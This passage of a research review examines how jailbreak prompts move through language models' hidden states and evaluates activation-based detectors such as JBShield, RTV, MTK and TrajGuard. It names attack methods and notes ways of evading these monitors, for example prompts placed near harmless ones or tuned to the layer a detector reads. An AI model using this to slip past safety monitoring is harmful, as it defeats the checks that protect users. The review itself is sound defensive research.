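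They then tested whether the vector from one type of jailbreak could stop the other types. They subtracted a vector from the hidden states while the model answered jailbreaks that had succeeded before. The table gives the percentage that still succeeded, averaged over vectors and types. For the middle column, they first removed from each vector the component that separates harmful from harmless requests.

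| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harm component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT-7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The vector from optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the three models where the researchers tested it. However, this kind of transfer is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears. In most of the models, jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmful direction, so subtracting one pushes the hidden state towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed that such a push makes models refuse even harmless requests. The same push could therefore stop two jailbreaks that work in different ways.

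The middle column partly addresses this objection. Removing the harm component made the vectors much less effective in six of the seven models, so much of their effect came from that component. Without it, they still outperformed random vectors, so they may also have something else in common. In the seventh model, MPT-7B, removing the component made almost no difference. Subtracting the vectors also reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points in Qwen, up to 5 in the Llama models and up to 2.8 in the others.

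Ball and colleagues also measured how harmful a prompt appeared in the hidden states. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, and used the average difference between the two versions' hidden states as a harmfulness vector. In most models, successful jailbreaks were clearly less similar to this vector at the end of the instruction than the same requests without a jailbreak. The size of the drop did not track how often a jailbreak succeeded. Asking for a poem produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33 per cent of the time on Vicuna-13B, while a role-play prompt that succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Qwen produced a small drop.

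This vector may not measure harmfulness. Ball and colleagues checked it by showing that adding it makes models refuse, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens. In an earlier experiment with two kinds of jailbreak on one model, Zou and colleagues found that the model could still tell harmful from harmless instructions during the attack. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the prompt instead, they generally found a smaller drop. Some of what they call reduced harmfulness may therefore be reduced refusal.

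The strongest evidence against a common mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They tested 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made from 300 harmful prompts and 35 attack methods, on five open models, including Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent in three models and was at least 70 per cent in the other two for attack types included in the training data.

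When Kirch and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy often fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and usually averaged less than 70 per cent. Only Ministral-8B, which had no specific safety training, gave consistently better results. The researchers conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt.

The researchers also argue that some of these features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. Non-linear probes predicted success only slightly better than linear ones, so the argument rests mainly on a second experiment, in which they used each probe to guide changes to the model's hidden states. Across the five models, 21.0 per cent of 100 plain harmful requests succeeded without changes to the hidden states. Changes guided by a non-linear probe, a small neural network, raised this to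 41.0 per cent or lowered it to 4.8 per cent. Changes guided by a linear probe raised it only to 27.8 per cent or lowered it only to 15.2 per cent.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions do, because Ball and colleagues asked what stops a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues asked what predicts its success. Different attacks could all weaken the refusal signal through different mechanisms, each leaving a different pattern in the model's activations. The probes may also have learned to recognise attack types. Some types succeed far more often than others, so a probe can score well this way, and the clusters that Ball and colleagues plotted suggest that the types are easy to tell apart. Recognising known types would not help a probe predict whether a new type would succeed. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist that their probes did not find.

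For detection, the failure on new attack types matters more than the success of steering, because a detector has to recognise an attack before anyone has labelled examples of it. *TERM* gives weaker evidence of the same problem. No single region in its plots contained all the jailbreak families, whichever of four sets of benign prompts the plots included.

### A closed boundary around harmful prompts

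In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to small samples. Many earlier studies plotted only about 100 prompts of each kind. One of them, *JailbreakLens* (2024), tested seven jailbreak methods on five models and linked misleading hidden states to changes in a few key components. When Gao and colleagues repeated its plot with 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, the line no longer separated the two groups, and about half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts.

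The researchers analysed 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B, including jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They took the last token's hidden state at every layer and reduced it to two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. Harmful prompts formed a contained cluster, and the researchers call its edge the safety boundary. This boundary encloses the prompts that the model detects as harmful and refuses, rather than safe prompts, so a jailbreak succeeds by moving outside it.

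The position of jailbreaks in the representation space depended on the layer. In the early layers they were scattered widely outside the boundary. In the middle layers they were closer to benign prompts, and in the deepest layers they gathered and partly overlapped the harmful cluster again. Researchers studying the same model could therefore reach different conclusions because they examined different layers.

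To measure the boundary, the researchers pushed the hidden states of harmful prompts a distance s in a random direction u:

a′ = a + s · u

Gao and colleagues measured the defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that fail, as s increased. It started above 99 per cent and then fell. At the first layer, it fell most steeply at distances between 10 and 20. They use the distance where the rate falls most steeply to estimate how far away the boundary is, and this estimate increased with layer depth.

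This test is indirect evidence for a boundary. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step of length 20 typically moves a point about 0.3 along any given direction, including the refusal direction. The test may therefore measure how much noise the model tolerates before refusal breaks down, rather than how far a jailbreak has to move the hidden state. Hidden states also tend to be longer in deeper layers, which could by itself explain why larger steps were needed there.

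The claim that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign prompts has a similar weakness. It is based on two-dimensional plots, and such a boundary may exist in the full representation space. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports that linear classifiers distinguished benign, refused and jailbreak inputs almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of a model that takes images as well as text.

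Gao and colleagues also built a defence that pulls stray hidden states back towards the harmful cluster. It changes each coordinate x as follows:

x′ = μ + α · tanh(β · (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates at that layer, and tanh levels off at 1 and −1. Values near the mean hardly change, while extreme values end up within α of it. For instance, with μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a value of 0.2 stays at 0.20 but a value of 6 becomes 1.99. An automatic search chose α, β and the layers to change, balancing the level of protection and the number of layers changed. In Vicuna-7B, it favoured layers 5 and 12.

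The researchers report an average defence success rate of over 98 per cent. The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed for four attacks on 50 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama-2-7B, no defence | Llama-2-7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimised for each request | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| AutoDAN, an optimised readable prompt | 6 | 44 | 98 | 100 |
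| PAIR, a prompt refined by another model | 30 | 76 | 72 | 92 |
| DeepInception, a fixed template | 10 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

The average of these four figures is 98 per cent for Llama 2 but 69.5 per cent for Vicuna. The defence was perfect against suffixes on both models, which is unsurprising because the researchers had tuned it on a suffix attack. (The AutoDAN in the table is not the suffix method of the same name.) The researchers attribute the poorer results on Vicuna to its weak safety training, which leaves the boundary unclear, although Vicuna is the model on which they had mapped the boundary.

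Another defence, which first asks the model to analyse the user's intention, stopped all of these attacks on both models. But it took almost twice as long per query on Vicuna and lowered the average quality of ordinary answers from 3.28 to 2.69 out of 5. With the boundary defence, the quality score was 3.33 and the running time barely changed.

Another of their measurements counts against the explanation behind the defence. The defence raised the share of jailbreak hidden states in the harmful region from under 40 per cent to 100 per cent, yet AutoDAN still succeeded in 56 per cent of cases on Vicuna. If AutoDAN's prompts were among those moved into that region, having a hidden state there is not enough to make the model refuse.

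### The first words of the answer

All of these studies compare prompts, or states near the end of the prompt. *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a student project by Xu at Dartmouth, compares answers. Xu gave Llama-3.2-1B 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful prompts that each had their own learned suffix, then averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens of each answer. The model complied with only 47 of the harmful prompts and refused 752.

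Xu measured each test answer's average distance to its five nearest neighbours in each group of training answers. Refusals lay close together, with an average distance of 1.33. Harmful answers were scattered, and lay about as far from one another (2.98) as from refusals (2.91). At layer 9, where the groups were most distinct, harmful answers were about as well separated from benign answers as from refusals. This is evidence against the idea that harmful answers blend in with benign ones, at least in their opening words.

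A detector that compared each output's distance from refusals with its distance from other harmful answers had an AUROC of 0.960. Its accuracy was 88.3 per cent, but the test set had 226 refusals and 14 harmful answers, so labelling every output a refusal would have been 94.2 per cent accurate. The detector also had an easier task than a deployed one, which has to tell harmful answers from ordinary helpful ones. A good score may partly reflect the fact that refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases.

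### Which claim each result supports

On real chatbots, there is more evidence that jailbreaks leave the harmful region than that they enter the safe one. Jain and colleagues' results on small models support the claim that jailbreaks enter the safe region. Arditi and colleagues' result also supports it, but only for one suffix and along the refusal direction. Gao and colleagues' plots and the work on models that take images support the weaker claim that jailbreaks leave the harmful region without fully joining the benign prompts. Lin and colleagues' finding that suffix attacks stop about halfway is consistent with this weaker claim.

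Ball and colleagues show that most successful jailbreaks move away from the harmful direction, which is compatible with both the claim that jailbreaks leave the harmful region and the claim that they enter the safe one. Kirch and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues studied what makes an attack succeed, but did not measure where it lies relative to safe prompts. Xu's harmful answers were scattered between the other two groups, which fits the first claim better than the second, but 47 answers from a very small model are weak evidence.

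None of these studies tests whether answers drift towards the harmful region as the model generates them. Most measure the hidden states at one point near the end of the prompt, and Xu used eight tokens, fewer than Liu and colleagues needed to see the shift in Llama-2-7B.

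## Detectors that read the prompt's hidden states

A detector that reads the prompt's hidden states can block a jailbreak before the model writes any harmful text, and it adds little computation. However, it can't use the model's answer to classify the prompt. Researchers built several such detectors for open models in 2025 and 2026, each with its own assumption about where jailbreak prompts lie in representation space.

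### Directions that mark a jailbreak

Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, borrowed an idea from neuroscience, that a network settles into semi-stable states and a strong enough push can move it from one to another. They looked for a "safe" and a "jailbroken" state in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 1,850 jailbreak prompts collected online with malicious cybersecurity questions, ran the combined prompts through the model, and had GPT-4o judge which had worked. Their safe state therefore represents failed jailbreaks, not harmless requests.

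A classifier trained to predict from the last token's hidden state whether a jailbreak would work did best at layer 9, with 69.4 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts. The same kind of classifier reached only 56.4 per cent when its input came from a separate small model that processed the prompt's text. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the outcome that this text-based method did not capture.

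Chia and Pan then projected the layer-9 hidden states onto three axes, using the labels to choose axes that separated the groups. Safe and jailbroken states formed well-defined clusters in this projection. Axes chosen in this way tend to make groups look distinct, so the 69.4 per cent is a better guide to how separable the two states are. To test whether the difference between the clusters affects behaviour, they added it to the hidden states x of failed jailbreaks:

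x′ = x + α · (μ_J − μ_F)Wᵀ

Here μ_J and μ_F are the centroids of the successful and failed jailbreaks in three dimensions, Wᵀ maps the difference back to the full space, and α sets the size of the shift.

In two trial rounds, Chia and Pan found 99 prompts that failed without the shift but succeeded both times with it. They then ran each prompt five more times with the shift and ten times without it. For nine of the 99, the shift made harmful answers significantly more common, while a random shift had no significant effect. This is weak evidence, because a test at the 5 per cent level can produce up to about five such results in 99 by chance. Chia and Pan suggest using these states for monitoring, but they did not set a threshold for flagging prompts. Both of their clusters consist of malicious prompts, so the study also does not show how close successful jailbreaks come to harmless requests.

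Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, did build a detector from such directions. They assume that a jailbreak prompt still registers as harmful inside the model but adds a second signal that makes the model comply. JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds both signals, which they call the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept.

To calibrate the detector for one type of attack, they use 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of that type. They pair harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtract the last-token hidden state of one from that of the other, and find the single direction v_T that best accounts for the differences. They find the jailbreak direction v_J in the same way from jailbreak and harmful prompts. Each concept has its own layer, where the two groups being compared are least alike. A new prompt x then gets two scores:

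s_T = cos(h(x) − μ_S, v_T)

s_J = cos(h(x) − μ_U, v_J)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state at the relevant layer, and μ_S and μ_U are the harmless and harmful centroids. The threshold for each score is the value that best separates the two calibration groups.

The researchers also looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each direction favours. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction favoured words such as "caution" and "warning", and for several attacks the jailbreak direction favoured "sure". For Puzzler, an attack that replaces the request with indirect clues, both directions favoured mostly meaningless fragments.

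JBShield is consistent with the weaker claim about intrusion, that jailbreaks leave the harmful region without reaching the safe one. It requires a prompt to lie in the harmful direction from the harmless centroid, but its cosine score does not depend on the distance. A prompt halfway between the harmless and harmful centroids can therefore score almost as high as a plain harmful request. This may be why JBShield still detects the toxic concept in suffix attacks, which Lin and colleagues found lie about halfway between the two.

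In tests on five open models and nine attacks, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95 and an average F1 of 0.94. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The comparison with other detectors is hard to interpret because, for several of them, accuracy seems to mean only the share of jailbreaks caught. The tests reportedly used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing should have an accuracy of 0.50, but the paper lists these detectors at 0.00.

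One of their tests checks whether JBShield responds to the harmful request or to the text around it. They took 850 jailbreak prompts made with AutoDAN, which wraps a request in an optimised role-play text, and replaced each harmful request with a harmless one. JBShield correctly accepted at least 91 per cent of these prompts in three models. In the other two, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it wrongly flagged 692 and 686 of them, so it was mostly reacting to the role-play text.

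### Outliers from both clusters

*Revisiting JBShield* later showed that an attack built for JBShield defeats it, and proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which needs no jailbreak examples. On Llama-3-8B, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state of each of the prompt's last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32. It uses only these 15 numbers from the hidden states.

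The researchers used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to compute the refusal directions and to fit two clusters of profiles, each with its own centroid and covariance matrix. RTV measures the Mahalanobis distance d from a new prompt to each cluster and keeps the smaller one:

M(x) = min(d_S(x), d_U(x))

RTV flags the prompt if M is above a threshold set so that 95 per cent of calibration prompts fall below it. With 100 prompts per cluster, the threshold was about 4.7. Like JBShield, RTV relies on jailbreaks leaving the harmful region without reaching the safe one, but it flags prompts that fit neither cluster. It lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them.

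As an invented example, suppose a prompt's profile has only two numbers, its alignment with the refusal direction at layers 18 and 32. Harmless prompts average −0.20 at layer 18 and −0.10 at layer 32, while harmful prompts average 0.20 and 0.30. In both clusters, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.05, and the two numbers vary independently. A jailbreak prompt has the profile (−0.04, 0.08).

The jailbreak's ordinary distance is √(0.16² + 0.18²) = 0.24 from the harmless centroid and √(0.24² + 0.22²) = 0.33 from the harmful one, so a nearest-centroid rule would classify it as harmless. But harmless prompts rarely lie that far from their centroid. The jailbreak is 4.0 standard deviations away on the first number and 3.6 on the second, so its Mahalanobis distance from the harmless cluster is √(4.0² + 3.6²) = 5.38. Its distance from the harmful cluster is √(6.0² + 4.4²) = 7.44, so M, the smaller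 of the two, is 5.38. If the clusters are bell-shaped, only 5 per cent of a cluster's own members lie more than 2.45 from its centroid. With a threshold of 2.45, RTV flags the jailbreak.

| Invented prompt | Profile | Distance from harmless cluster | Distance from harmful cluster | Nearest centroid | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak between the clusters | (−0.04, 0.08) | 5.38 | 7.44 | harmless | flags |
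| Jailbreak among harmless prompts | (−0.16, −0.05) | 1.41 | 11.40 | harmless | passes |
| Plain harmful request | (0.22, 0.25) | 12.62 | 1.12 | harmful | passes |

Both rules miss the second jailbreak because its profile is typical of harmless prompts. The example follows the usual definition of the refusal direction, in which harmful prompts score higher. The plots in *Revisiting JBShield* use the opposite signs, but reversing every sign leaves the distances unchanged.

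A rule that compares the two distances would also let the first jailbreak through, since 5.38 is less than 7.44. Representational Contrastive Scoring, a detector for models that take images as well as text, compares distances in this way. It can still catch a jailbreak like this one if someone has first collected similar attacks and included them in its malicious reference examples.

The main test of RTV used 100 harmless prompts, 100 harmful ones and 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. The median M was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts and 7.1 for the attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, RTV flagged all 164 attacks, and the false positives were 7 harmless prompts and 3 harmful ones. At a rate of 1 per cent, it flagged 133 of the attacks (81.1 per cent). The AUROC of 0.994 and detection rate of 99.9 per cent quoted earlier are averages over five choices of calibration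 prompts.

These rates are for a single attack that suits RTV well, because every version of it pushed the hidden state along the refusal direction at layer 18 or layer 32, and RTV measures alignment with that direction at both layers. The researchers also tested RTV, without recalibrating it, on nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each. The table compares RTV's detection rates with the accuracy of JBShield, which had 30 examples of each attack to learn from, both in per cent.

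| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks collected online | 91 | 96 |
| Suffix attack of 2023 | 98 | 88 |
| Template with a suffix found by random search | 100 | 100 |
| AutoDAN, an optimised readable prompt | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR, a prompt refined by another model | 77 | 58 |
| DrAttack, a request split into pieces | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzler, indirect clues | 99 | 100 |
| Translation into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
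| Base64, an encoding of the text | 97 | 100 |

RTV did worst on PAIR and AutoDAN, which both produce readable text. The researchers explain that PAIR's prompts lie close to harmless ones, as the second jailbreak does in the invented example.

### Patterns learned from labelled attacks

Other detectors learn from examples of jailbreaks and make no assumption about where they should lie. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, studied eight models, including one with a different architecture called Mamba. At each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all their prompts into a three-dimensional array X, indexed by prompt i, token position t and coordinate j. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

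X(i, t, j) ≈ a₁(i)b₁(t)c₁(j) + … + a₂₀(i)b₂₀(t)c₂₀(j)

Each pattern has one list of numbers for the prompts, one for the positions and one for the coordinates. The 20 values a₁(i) to a₂₀(i) summarise prompt i, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples which values are typical of jailbreaks.

The classifier had high F1 scores in all eight models, even in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that adversarial intent shows up soon after the model starts processing the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the classifier detects differences in wording. Most of the jailbreaks they used assign the model a persona or tell it to ignore its rules, so they are worded very differently from ordinary requests. A text-only classifier like the one Chia and Pan trained would help separate the two explanations.

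Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifier to change how the model ran, and tested this on 100 harmless and 100 jailbreak prompts. At every layer, the classifier estimated the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak, and the model skipped the layers where this exceeded 0.7. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose safety training had been undone, so that its own refusals would not affect the result. A second language model judged the answers, and the researchers reviewed unclear cases by hand.

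| What the model skipped | Jailbreaks stopped (true positives) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (false negatives) | Harmless prompts answered normally (true negatives) | Harmless prompts disrupted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 78 | 22 | 94 | 6 |
| Attention only | 61 | 39 | 92 | 8 |

These counts are based on the model's answers, not the classifier's verdicts, so a jailbreak counts as stopped even if the model produced garbled or cut-off text. The paper gives no success rate for the same prompts without the intervention, so some of the 78 stopped jailbreaks might have failed anyway. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same online collection, and the researchers did not test suffix attacks or PAIR. Most of the 22 successful jailbreaks were persona prompts that keep repeating their instructions.

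*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a simpler rule and far more data. It compares a new prompt with about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, some of which include images. At each layer, it finds the most similar examples and calculates what share of them are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

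They looked for thresholds that flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless validation examples. With Phi-3.5-Vision, the detector flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless text prompts in a separate test set. When they moved it to Gemma-4-E2B, with new reference examples but the old threshold, its F1 on text was 0.62. Recalibrating the threshold alone raised this to 0.79. An operator who changes models would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold, and could expect more false alarms than in validation.

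### One layer or many

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that no single layer is enough to detect jailbreaks. Their detector, MTK, follows how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. It uses 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts and no jailbreaks. At each layer it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's last-token hidden state, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

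If a prompt's ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, they have ranks 1 to 10, which average 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts have ranks 31 to 40, which average 35.5. Suppose a jailbreak has an average rank of 6 at layer 5, 35.5 at layer 18 and 7 at layer 28. A detector that read only layer 5 or layer 28 would classify it as harmless.

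In a 32-layer model, MTK therefore describes each prompt by a sequence of 32 average ranks. It trains an isolation forest on the sequences from harmless prompts. An isolation forest detects outliers by how few random splits it takes to separate them from other data. MTK flags a prompt if its outlier score is higher than those of, say, 95 per cent of harmless prompts.

MTK assumes that jailbreaks do enter the safe region, but only at some layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts were close to harmful prompts around layers 16 to 20 and drifted towards harmless ones after about layer 22. They argue that the layers where a jailbreak looks harmful depend on the model and the attack, so a detector that reads one fixed layer will miss some jailbreaks. An attacker who knows which layer the detector reads can also try to make the prompt look harmless there.

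In tests of ten attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.940. It had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. About a third of the harmful reference prompts came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the test jailbreaks, although the researchers say they took the reference and test prompts from different datasets. This overlap probably does not explain the whole result, since reference sets with other harmful prompts gave broadly similar scores in a smaller comparison.

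MTK reached an AUROC of 0.940 against PAIR on Llama-3-8B, where RTV caught only 58 per cent of PAIR's prompts. The RTV paper describes such attacks as a fundamental challenge for any detector that reads hidden states. MTK's result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from RTV's narrow profile of 15 numbers, although each team generated its own prompts and the two reported different measures.

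Other results on the number of layers are mixed. Restricted to one layer, RTV flagged 97.6 per cent of the attacks on JBShield at layer 18 and 95.1 per cent at layer 32, but only 68.9 per cent at layer 25. A single well-chosen layer was thus nearly enough to detect this attack, which RTV's own researchers had designed. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that the jailbreak signal is strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last. MTK worked better with the deeper half of the layers than with the shallower half, and best with all of them.

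The studies also differ on which way jailbreaks move. The attacks on JBShield lay between the two clusters at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful one by layer 32, whereas the AutoDAN prompts in the MTK study moved towards the harmless one. The studies used different attacks and measured position in different ways. A detector designed around either pattern could miss attacks that follow the other, which is a good reason to combine layers. Liu and colleagues combine eight layers in a detector that follows the answer as the model writes it.

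### False alarms

Harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake, are a harder false-alarm test than ordinary requests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call them pseudo-malicious prompts. In the plots in *TERM*, some jailbreak families overlap with benign inputs that include such prompts.

At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, MTK flagged 2 per cent of pseudo-malicious ones and caught 95 per cent of suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B. HSF, a detector that classifies the hidden states of the last layer, flagged 32 per cent of the pseudo-malicious prompts and caught 38 per cent of the attacks. MTK had an advantage because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the pseudo-malicious test prompts. The researchers therefore gave seven competing detectors similar examples. All seven then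 flagged fewer pseudo-malicious prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks.

The table shows the percentage of suffix attacks that two detectors caught at different false-positive rates. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is high for a public service. HiddenDetect is an earlier detector that scores how closely a prompt's hidden states align with a refusal direction.

| False-positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect |
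|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 3 |
| 1 | 74 | 52 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 74 |
| 5 | 93 | 83 |
| 10 | 95 | 88 |

MTK missed about a quarter of the suffix attacks at the 1 per cent rate that Carlini and Wagner recommend for such comparisons, and about four in five at 0.1 per cent.

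## Detectors that follow the answer as it is written

A detector that reads the answer has more evidence than one that reads only the prompt, because the model must compute hidden states for any harmful text it writes. But by the time the detector flags an answer, the model has already written part of it. TrajGuard (Liu et al., released April 2026, Findings of ACL 2026) applies the idea of safe and harmful regions in representation space to answers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have instead published work on trained probes.

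### How TrajGuard scores an answer

Liu and colleagues fitted their benign and harmful regions to prompts alone. They left out harmful answers because many models refuse malicious prompts, so such answers are often missing or cut short. TrajGuard therefore compares each answer only with prompts.

At each new token, the detector reads the hidden states at eight layers. In each layer l it averages the last three tokens, reduces the result to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, and compares two Mahalanobis distances:

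r(l, t) = d_B(l, t) − d_M(l, t)

Here d_B is the distance to the benign centroid and d_M the distance to the malicious one, so r is positive when the answer is closer to the malicious centroid. Single tokens give noisy values. The detector therefore takes a mean of r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages the eight layers to get r̄(t). It then updates a running score that starts at zero:

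p(t) = 0.2 · r̄(t) + 0.8 · p(t − 1)

Liu and colleagues set the threshold γ so that 99.5 per cent of scores on harmless validation examples fall below it. The safety margin is γ minus the score. When the score stays at or above γ for three tokens in a row, the model pauses, and a language model acting as judge reads the prompt and the partial answer. In the main tests, the same model wrote and judged the answer. If the judge finds the answer unsafe, the answer ends there; otherwise, the score returns to zero and the model continues.

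In an invented example, γ is 1 and r̄ jumps to 2 and stays there. The running score rises through 0.40, 0.72, 0.98, 1.18, 1.34 and 1.48, and the detector calls the judge at the sixth token. If r̄ is instead 4 for one token and then 0, the score peaks at 0.8 and the detector doesn't call the judge. A long harmless opening delays the alarm only a little. If r̄ stays at −2 for 20 tokens before jumping to 2, the detector calls the judge at the ninth token after the jump instead of the sixth.

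The method needs no training, but it needs some jailbreak examples to choose the eight layers. For each layer, Liu and colleagues measured how far they had to push a jailbreak's hidden state in a random direction before it left the harmful region. They kept the layers where this distance was shortest, which are those where jailbreaks already lie near the edge of the harmful region or outside it. This may partly explain why the detector classifies jailbreak prompts as benign at first.

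### What TrajGuard stopped

Liu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the average success rate across the twelve attacks, as a percentage. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to recognise harmful text.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
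| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers summarise these results as a detection rate of 95 per cent. That figure is 100 minus the average attack success rate, so it includes attacks that would have failed without any defence, which were 35 per cent of the total. TrajGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by about 92 per cent. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, 5 per cent of attacks succeeded with TrajGuard, but the researchers give no success rate without it.

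The comparison with the two filters favours TrajGuard, because the filters read only the prompt while TrajGuard's judge also read the answer. A fairer comparison is with a version of TrajGuard that had no geometric check and called the judge every 40 tokens. On harmless requests to Vicuna-7B, both versions raised the false-positive rate by 1.0 percentage point, but the full version added 190 milliseconds per answer and the judge-only version added 750. Liu and colleagues give no attack success rate for the judge-only version. Their tests therefore show that using hidden states to decide when to call the judge reduces the delay, but they don't show whether this catches attacks the judge would otherwise miss.

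TrajGuard stopped none of 200 ordinary instructions. Vicuna-7B alone refused 37 per cent of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points to that rate, Llama Guard 3 added 8.4 and Qwen3Guard added 12.4. However, TrajGuard called its judge an average of 0.47 times per XSTest request, compared with 0.06 times per ordinary instruction. Harmless answers on alarming subjects evidently drift towards the harmful region too, and the judge prevents most of them from becoming false alarms.

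TrajGuard detected suffix attacks after 22 tokens on average, attacks written in cipher after 55, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, after 86. A service that displays each word as it is generated would already have shown the user that much of the answer. The tests capped answers at 128 tokens, so they do not cover harm that begins after that point.

Ciphers and DeepInception were also among the hardest attacks to stop, each succeeding 14 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of these two attacks, the rates fell to about 7 and 2.5 per cent. The geometric check was unchanged, so it must already have flagged many of the attacks that the original judge then let through.

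The rule of three consecutive tokens is a compromise between missed attacks and false positives. On Vicuna-7B, it let 5 per cent of attacks succeed and added 1.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on harmless requests. Calling the judge after a single token above the threshold changed these figures to 2 per cent and 8.9 points, and waiting for five tokens changed them to 10 per cent and 0.8 points.

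### Drift or camouflage

The drift that Liu and colleagues report appears to contradict Khanna and colleagues' claim that jailbreak completions sit among safe ones, which would camouflage them. Their different methods might explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared answers with requests at selected layers, while Khanna and colleagues compared completions with one another, using a trained average over layers.

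The choice of reference set could matter. Instructions for building a bomb could lie closer to a request for such instructions than to a request for a recipe, and still lie among other step-by-step answers. Liu and colleagues plotted benign answers as a baseline, and these stayed in the benign region. Harmless answers on alarming subjects would be a stricter baseline, and the XSTest results suggest that many of these probably drift out of that region too. Xu's small study compared answers with answers, and the harmful ones did not blend in with the benign ones. Using answers as the reference set may therefore not be enough by itself to make harmful answers look benign.

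The difference in layers could also matter. In Liu and colleagues' plots for Llama-2-7B, safe and unsafe prompts separated clearly in the middle and later layers, so the choice of layer affects where a text appears to lie. But those plots don't include answers. Khanna and colleagues also trained their average to push safe and unsafe examples apart, which should have made overlap less likely.

Another possible explanation is that a single vector for a whole answer hides a change partway through. Suppose r is −1 for the first 37 tokens and +1 after that. Over a 60-token answer it averages −0.23, which counts as benign even though the last 23 tokens are all on the harmful side. Over 128 tokens the average is +0.42, so averaging hides the change only if the answer is short or the change comes late. Liu and colleagues plotted full answers alongside fragments and found similar risk in both, which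 is evidence that averaging isn't the whole explanation, at least for their choice of layers and regions.

Of the three explanations, Liu and colleagues tested only averaging on answers, and only indirectly. They did not fit regions to answers or try a trained average over layers. A direct test would measure one set of jailbreak answers against both safe requests and safe answers at the same layers.

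### The first eight steps in *TERM*

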